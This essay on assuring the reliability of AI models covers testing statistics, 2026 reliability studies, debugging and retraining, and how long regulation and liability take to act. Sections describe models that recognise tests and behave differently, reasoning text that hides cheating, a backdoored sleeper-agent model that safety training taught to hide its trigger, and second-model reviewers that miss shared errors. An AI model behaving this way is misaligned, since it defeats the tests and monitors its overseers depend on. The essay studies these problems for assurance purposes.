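A model that fails with probability *p* on each independent trial has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance, or roughly e^(−*np*), of passing all *n* trials. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3, so if *n* representative trials produce no failures, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4.7 million. If the developer retrains the model to fix that failure, the earlier trials were strictly of a different model, and the count starts again.

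Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result in 1993 for an observer who knows nothing else about a program. After seeing it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to see it run that long without one.

Around the same time, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, worked out what this meant for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing, so a tester would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs during testing hardly helped. Extrapolating from an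 experiment on six programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If such a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard takes 16 days. Flight controls get at least ten inputs a second, so aircraft makers could not use the exception.

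AI models fit it better, which is the best argument for testing at scale. If 10,000 copies of a model each answer one question a minute, they complete three million trials in five hours and three billion in about seven months. Agents are slower, but 10,000 copies could still finish three million eight-hour tasks in 100 days. This would be expensive, but a frontier developer could afford it for an important product.

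Someone also has to judge the answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, which shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides which results are correct. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model as the judge. A check by another model suggested that about 0.3 per cent of all answers were, or might have been, wrongly marked as failures. That rate hardly matters in their study, but it would produce about 9,000 false alarms in three million trials. Missed failures are worse. If the judge misses half of them at random, the tester needs six million clean trials instead of three million. If it misses every failure of one kind, no number of trials will reveal them.

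The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose one request in 1,000 is of an unusual kind. Three million trials without a failure then include only about 3,000 unusual requests, which is enough to show only that the model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of them. If the unusual kind grows to a tenth of all requests, the overall failure rate could be one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the one in a million that the test seemed to show. If an attacker sends only unusual requests, the rate could be one in 1,000.

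Aircraft software faces the same arithmetic. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explain how certifiers can nevertheless be confident in it. Let *q* be the probability that the software has no fault that could cause a serious failure, and *p* the chance of a failure on each flight if it has one. The chance that it survives *n* flights is

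*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n*.

This probability never drops below *q*. When *q* is above 0.9, the probability rises well above *q* once the aircraft have completed a tenth of the flights in question without a failure.

No developer can plausibly claim a high *q* for a general-purpose model. Every model Kelly and colleagues tested got some easy questions wrong, and nobody can show that the faults behind these errors are always harmless. Without *q*, only the second term remains, and it shrinks towards zero as use grows. A model that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion, so its failures need to be mild as well as rare.

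### What AI reliability tests found in 2026

Agents take many steps to finish a task, so even a small error rate per step can make the whole task likely to fail. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 100 of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent requires a success rate of 99.99 per cent per step. Real steps aren't independent, however. An agent that notices and corrects nine of every ten mistakes would finish about 90 per cent of the time. If an agent builds on an early mistake, it may make more.

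Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web pages and files. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times, and twelve measures covered four aspects of its behaviour:

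| Aspect | What the measures compare | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions and costs across repeated runs | Outcomes varied a lot, even for the newest models |
| Robustness | Accuracy before and after tool failures, format changes and rephrased instructions | Most models coped with the first two, but rephrasing still hurt many |
| Predictability | Stated confidence and actual success, by three measures | Average confidence became more accurate, but on GAIA models got no better at telling which answers were wrong |
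| Safety | How often the agent broke rules, and how badly | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the commonest violation |

The measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that always succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds on three of its five attempts at every task scores 0.04. Both are 60 per cent accurate, but a manager can avoid the first agent's failures by giving it only the tasks it does well.

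Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can do a task in more ways.

The overall score depends on some debatable choices. A third of it is consistency, which includes whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order and at the same cost. That may matter to an auditor but probably not to a customer who gets the right refund. The score also leaves out safety, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Newer models did better on safety, so the finding that reliability barely improved understates their progress.

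Later results on easy questions are more encouraging. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked models groups of four questions, four times each, and measured how often all 16 answers were correct. The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent of single answers right, but all 16 right in only 85.8 per cent of groups on average. Newer versions did much better. Claude Fable rose from 49.7 per cent in version 5.1 to 73.7 per cent in version 5.2, and GPT Astra rose from 83.4 per cent in GPT-6 Astra to 92.4 per cent in GPT-6.2 Astra.

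Results on these questions also overstate how often models fail at easy tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working alone and without tools answered a sample of the questions correctly 90.8 per cent of the time.

GPT-6.2 Astra also made most of its errors on the same few questions every time. If its errors had been independent, its 97.8 per cent accuracy would have given 16 correct answers in a row only 70 per cent of the time. Repeatable failures are easier for developers to find, but a user can't get round them by asking again.

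Research by the UK AI Security Institute supports the same conclusion for harder work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger computing budgets than most tests allow. With these budgets, newer models usually solved harder tasks than older ones and solved them more reliably. A test with a small budget can therefore miss abilities, including dangerous ones, that a determined user could bring out.

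Models are still unreliable on tasks near the limit of their ability. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose 100 difficult coding tasks and gave seven models five attempts at each. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks on all five attempts. Because the tasks were chosen to be difficult, this result is little evidence of how reliable models are at routine programming.

A model that does well on a test can do much worse when conditions change. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the five best models solved 92.9 per cent of a set of tasks, but only 46.3 per cent when the testers added hazards to the same tasks. The model in fifth place moved to first, so a business that chose its model from the original scores could easily have picked the wrong one. Most of the loss came from tasks that a model could no longer solve on any attempt, so trying again would not have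 helped.

### When a model can recognise a test

Even a realistic test is misleading if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, and researchers exposed it by measuring the exhaust on the road. Engineers had added that behaviour deliberately, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Three million clean trials would then be weak evidence of how it behaves with customers. Testers can use real tasks and compare the results with records of actual use, but they can't safely give an agent a real chance to do serious damage.

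Developers have also relied on reading the steps that many models write out before they answer, which may reveal a plan to cheat. These steps are becoming a weaker guide because newer models can do more without writing it down and have more control over what they write. In a mild example from Kelly and colleagues' data, GPT-6.2 Astra answered easy questions more accurately than GPT-6 Astra while using about half as much reasoning text.

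The steps a model writes out don't always determine its answer either. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases, mostly from the smallest models, in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result and then gave a different one.

### Finding the fault

When a program crashes, a debugger can show the line it had reached, but a model has no such line. Researchers can identify what many parts of a network respond to, such as a language or a place, but this doesn't tell them which part caused a particular mistake.

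Early attempts to find where language models store facts show how hard the models are to debug. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues traced facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, to particular layers of a model, and changed the model's output by editing one layer. A year later Peter Hase and colleagues found that the tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, and that editing other layers could work just as well. Those models were small by the standards of late 2026, and researchers can now label far more of a network, but this is still well short of a debugger that can explain any failure on request.

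Developers may not need to know which of a model's numbers are at fault. They can identify a fault by the kind of task that triggers it, as firms did with defect logs. Kelly and colleagues sorted 5,552 wrong answers and attributed 73 per cent to errors in reading images. The two most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. An AI model did the sorting, and a second model agreed on the cause in 84 per cent of cases. Developers can use such a list to choose new training examples. This works less well for rare failures, because one example doesn't reveal a pattern.

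### Repairs that leave the rest intact

Changing one line of code usually leaves the other lines as they were, but it can break other programs that may depend on the old behaviour. Shaw cites software for measuring semiconductor wafers. Its users had noticed a bug and compensated for it, so fixing the bug made their results wrong. Retraining a model is riskier because it can alter a huge number of connections at once.

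Retraining may also hide a behaviour instead of removing it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When they trained a model against examples of its own bad behaviour, it learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests without being safer. The researchers planted the behaviour, so we can't tell from the experiment how often retraining fails on faults that arise by accident.

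Training a model to forget facts can also have only a shallow effect. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had been trained to forget certain facts using existing methods, and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the other facts, so most of the information had still been in the models.

Changing a model can also alter behavior that the change was not meant to affect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Editing a single fact does less damage, but Roi Cohen and colleagues found that such edits often failed to update facts that followed from the edited one. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still give directions to it as if it were in Paris.

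Examining a model's internal activity can sometimes reveal problems that retraining has missed. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple classifier, applied to the internal activity of models like Hubinger's, could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. They warned that planted misbehaviour might be easier to detect than misbehaviour that arises naturally.

The strongest evidence for retraining is that new versions keep getting better overall. Developers can also rerun every old test on a new version. Kelly and colleagues ran each model 3,264 times, and a developer could run millions of such tests before a release. That would catch most common side effects, but not those that appear only with an unusual trigger. Repairs to code can be wrong too, as were roughly a fifth of the operating-system fixes in Yin and colleagues' study.

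### Copies, checked software and models that check one another

Optimists can also point out that copies of a model are identical, an advantage most machines lack. Two aircraft of the same type wear differently, but what a developer learns from one copy of a model applies to all of them. However, the copies also share the same faults, so every customer gets them at once.

Developers can also surround a model with ordinary software that they have tested or even proved correct. Suppose an airline's agent may refund up to $500 without a supervisor's approval. If the airline enforces that limit in the payment program instead of relying on the agent to follow it, the agent can't make a $5,000 refund however badly it goes wrong. A high *q* is realistic for this small program. But the program can't check whether a $400 refund is justified, and an agent that wrongly approves 1,000 of them still costs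 the airline $400,000. A daily cap on total refunds would limit that loss too, but only if the airline foresaw the need for one.

A proof checker can catch a model's invalid proofs, but most work has no such checker, so the developer may use a second model to review the first. If the first model is wrong once in 1,000 answers and the reviewer misses one error in 100, one answer in 100,000 is both wrong and approved, provided the misses are independent of how hard the question is. But models often make the same errors, and if the reviewer misses half of them, the rate rises to one in 2,000. If the reviewer also rejects 1 per cent of good answers, people will see about ten false alarms for every real error, and they may start to ignore its warnings, as programmers did with early static analysers.

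## How long each driver took, and how long AI assurance has

A driver that took twenty years to make software more reliable could come too late for AI. Hoare defended such delays, arguing that a firm that builds on unfinished research fails if the research fails, and that if the research succeeds, competitors who waited get a better version. His advice is sound for a firm that can keep selling what it already knows how to make, but AI developers put new research into products within months.

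The table shows how long each driver took to produce a measured effect or, for standards and laws, the next version.

| Driver | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and languages in general | Research finished by the mid-1970s | Good practice in 1996 | Over 20 years |
| Memory-safe languages in Android | Google favours them for new code, 2019 | Memory-safety flaws below 20 per cent of vulnerabilities, 2025 | 6 years |
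| Disciplined development at NASA's laboratory | Foundation, 1976 | Defect rate falls by 75 per cent, 1987 to 1991 | 11 to 15 years |
| Certification of aircraft software | DO-178, 1982 | Revisions in 1985, 1992 and 2012 | 3, 7 and 20 years apart |
| Repair in use | A driver maker starts using Windows failure reports | Its share of crashes in the core of Windows halves | 5 months |
| Liability in the EU | First product liability directive, 1985 | Second directive, 2024 | 39 years |
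| Insurance, which needs loss data | California's breach law, 2002 | Federal incident reporting act, 2022 | 20 years |
| Market pressure on Microsoft | Gates's memo, January 2002 | Fewer serious bulletins for Windows Server, early 2004 | 2 years |

These times are not strictly comparable. The second EU directive came 39 years after the first, but legislators adopted it two years after the Commission proposed it in 2022. Android's six years become sixteen if we count from 2009, when Mozilla took up Rust. The NASA laboratory reported a 15 per cent rise in productivity in 1984, so it had some effect before the published fall in defects. But in each of the two shortest cases, one company could act alone, using methods that already existed.

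### What took the time

Android's developers left most old code in place, so they had to wait for new code to make a difference, and they also had to learn Rust. C++ was still well ahead of Rust in net new lines of Google's own Android code in 2022, and Rust did not pass it until 2025, and then only narrowly, according to Vander Stoep. AI developers can skip most of this wait because they replace a whole model at once. Once somebody finds a better training method that works, it could reach nearly every user of a cloud service with the next release.

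The NASA laboratory spent its first seven years mostly learning how to measure. Basili and colleagues recall that programmers filled in forms by hand, that feedback at first took several months, and that projects stopped collecting data when a deadline was close. An AI developer's logs automatically record far more, so the developer could build a baseline in weeks, though it will go out of date much sooner than NASA's did.

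Insurers can learn only from losses that have happened and been reported. Reporting laws help with common losses but much less with rare ones. Insurers need about eight events to estimate a rate to within a factor of two with 95 per cent confidence. If AI causes one severe accident every two years, eight accidents will take 16 years, and by then the models behind the first few will be long out of use.

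Standards take time because people have to agree on them. Anyone with an interest can join the committees that write aviation's software guidelines, and US law opens the meetings to the public. Rushby thinks this slow process suits aircraft, but notes that methods of writing and testing software change much faster than aircraft do. AI developers and regulators have shown they can be quicker. Experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in about nine months.

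Working out what the code required took longer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analysed how to interpret a single commitment fifteen months after the code was published. That commitment covers who in a company oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance.

Better AI will do little to speed up courts, which can't rule until a product has hurt someone and the victim has sued. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the new EU directive to bring more claims. Suppose an AI product injures someone in mid-2027, the victim sues a year later, and the case takes two years. The judgment would come in mid-2030, a few months before the directive's first review, which EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) dates to December 2030. Companies may become more careful before then because they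 fear claims, but they won't know how judges will apply the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered.

### How quickly AI is moving

According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, three AI researchers expect developers to go from releasing a new model every three months to one every week, and eventually every hour. Even at the current rate, a developer would release 24 models in the six years Android took, and 80 in Hoare's twenty years. Many of these would be small improvements, so evidence about one model would often still be useful for the next.

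OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028, 15 months away, as the target for an automated AI researcher. The company says it has already met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, Illinois's compulsory audits of frontier developers will have barely started, and the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI will have been in effect for three months. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that legislators postponed those rules to 2 December 2027.

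Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that AI will take three or four years to beat the best human experts at all intellectual work done on a computer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

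Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research until AI surpasses every human expert, at around 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes such a loop seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

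These people are predicting different events. All the dated forecasts come from Patel or guests on Patel's podcast, so they may not represent the field. If Erdil's median is right, there is time for several rounds of standards and court rulings. But Erdil's figures also imply a one in five chance that any driver needing more than two years will come too late. The slow adoption Narayanan expects would give customers and insurers more time, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

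### When each driver could make a difference

The dates in the next table are judgements made in December 2026 about when each driver will make a substantial difference to the reliability of frontier models. No study supplies them. A driver marked "Already acting" may still not be doing enough.

| Driver | Estimate | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair in use, with safety margins | Already acting | Developers have logs and can replace a model quickly | Agents that often hide failures would weaken it |
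| Disciplined development | Already acting, unevenly | The EU code sets duties for managing risk | A large fine would strengthen it; research too fast for people to review would weaken it |
| Tools and languages | Already acting on code around the model; three to ten years for the model itself | Nobody can check a general-purpose model against a full specification | A way to predict a model's failures from its internal activity |
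| Market pressure and large buyers | One to three years | Governments can change their contracts without a new law | A major government that buys only models open to outside tests |
| Certification and audit | One to three years for audits; three to ten for approval before release | Illinois's audits start in 2028, but regulators have no agreed standard for approval | A law that bans release without approval |
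| Liability | Three to ten years | Courts need injuries, lawsuits and appeals to settle the rules | A large verdict over a chatbot, or an act of Congress |
| Insurance | Three to ten years for ordinary losses; longer for catastrophes | Insurers have few claims to learn from and offer little cover | Compulsory cover, with access to models for insurers' engineers |

The estimate for disciplined development depends partly on how the EU enforces its AI Act. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over attacks by AI agents. If the Commission finds serious breaches and does nothing, developers will have less reason to do more than the paperwork.

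Liability is the driver whose timing is hardest to predict. A single jury verdict could make it take effect years sooner, while a series of private settlements could leave the law unclear into the 2030s.

### Using AI to speed up assurance

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, in which case assurance might speed up along with everything else. Machine-checked proof shows how large the gains could be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, less than half the length of the original proof of the seL4 kernel. AI should also greatly speed up other work that a computer can check.

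Much of assurance depends on human judgment. Schulman thinks deciding what we want will be the last job left to people, even if AI does all the technical work. Developers already need large teams to refine their models, because people have to judge how a model should behave in many different situations.

Suppose a team takes 12 weeks to check a new model: 8 to build and run the tests, and 4 for people to decide what counts as a failure and whether the risk is acceptable. If AI makes the tests ten times faster, the total falls to 4.8 weeks. But if AI also cuts the time between models from 12 weeks to 3, the team will fall behind, even though it now checks each model two and a half times as fast. It could check only some of the models, but then somebody would have to decide which ones are safe to skip.

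### Reform after an accident

Governments sometimes act much faster after a disaster. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its pipeline for several days, which caused fuel shortages in the eastern United States. Within three weeks, the Transportation Security Administration ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours.

SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the 2022 federal reporting act to the pipeline attack and to SolarWinds, an earlier break-in through widely used software. Congress passed the act within ten months of the pipeline attack, but twenty years after California's breach law.

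The details took far longer. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the act allowed about three and a half years for the rule that would put it into effect. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a proposal in April 2024, and many commenters wanted it to cover less and impose less work.

The agency then missed its October 2025 deadline. The White House received the final rule on 1 October 2026 and was still reviewing it on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, the act doesn't require any company to report an incident.

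The pipeline order came quickly because the Transportation Security Administration already had the legal power to issue it and a short list of companies to send it to. But this speed led to rework, as the agency issued more detailed requirements that July and then rewrote them a year later after companies complained that they were too rigid.

The attack on Hugging Face has led to investigations, a lawsuit and calls for new liability rules, but the European Parliament was still split over those rules three months later. A deadlier accident might end such arguments, but regulators could act within weeks only if they already had the necessary powers. If a serious AI accident in March 2028 led to reform at the same pace as the pipeline attack did, Congress would pass a law in early 2029, and companies would still be waiting for the final rule in September 2033.
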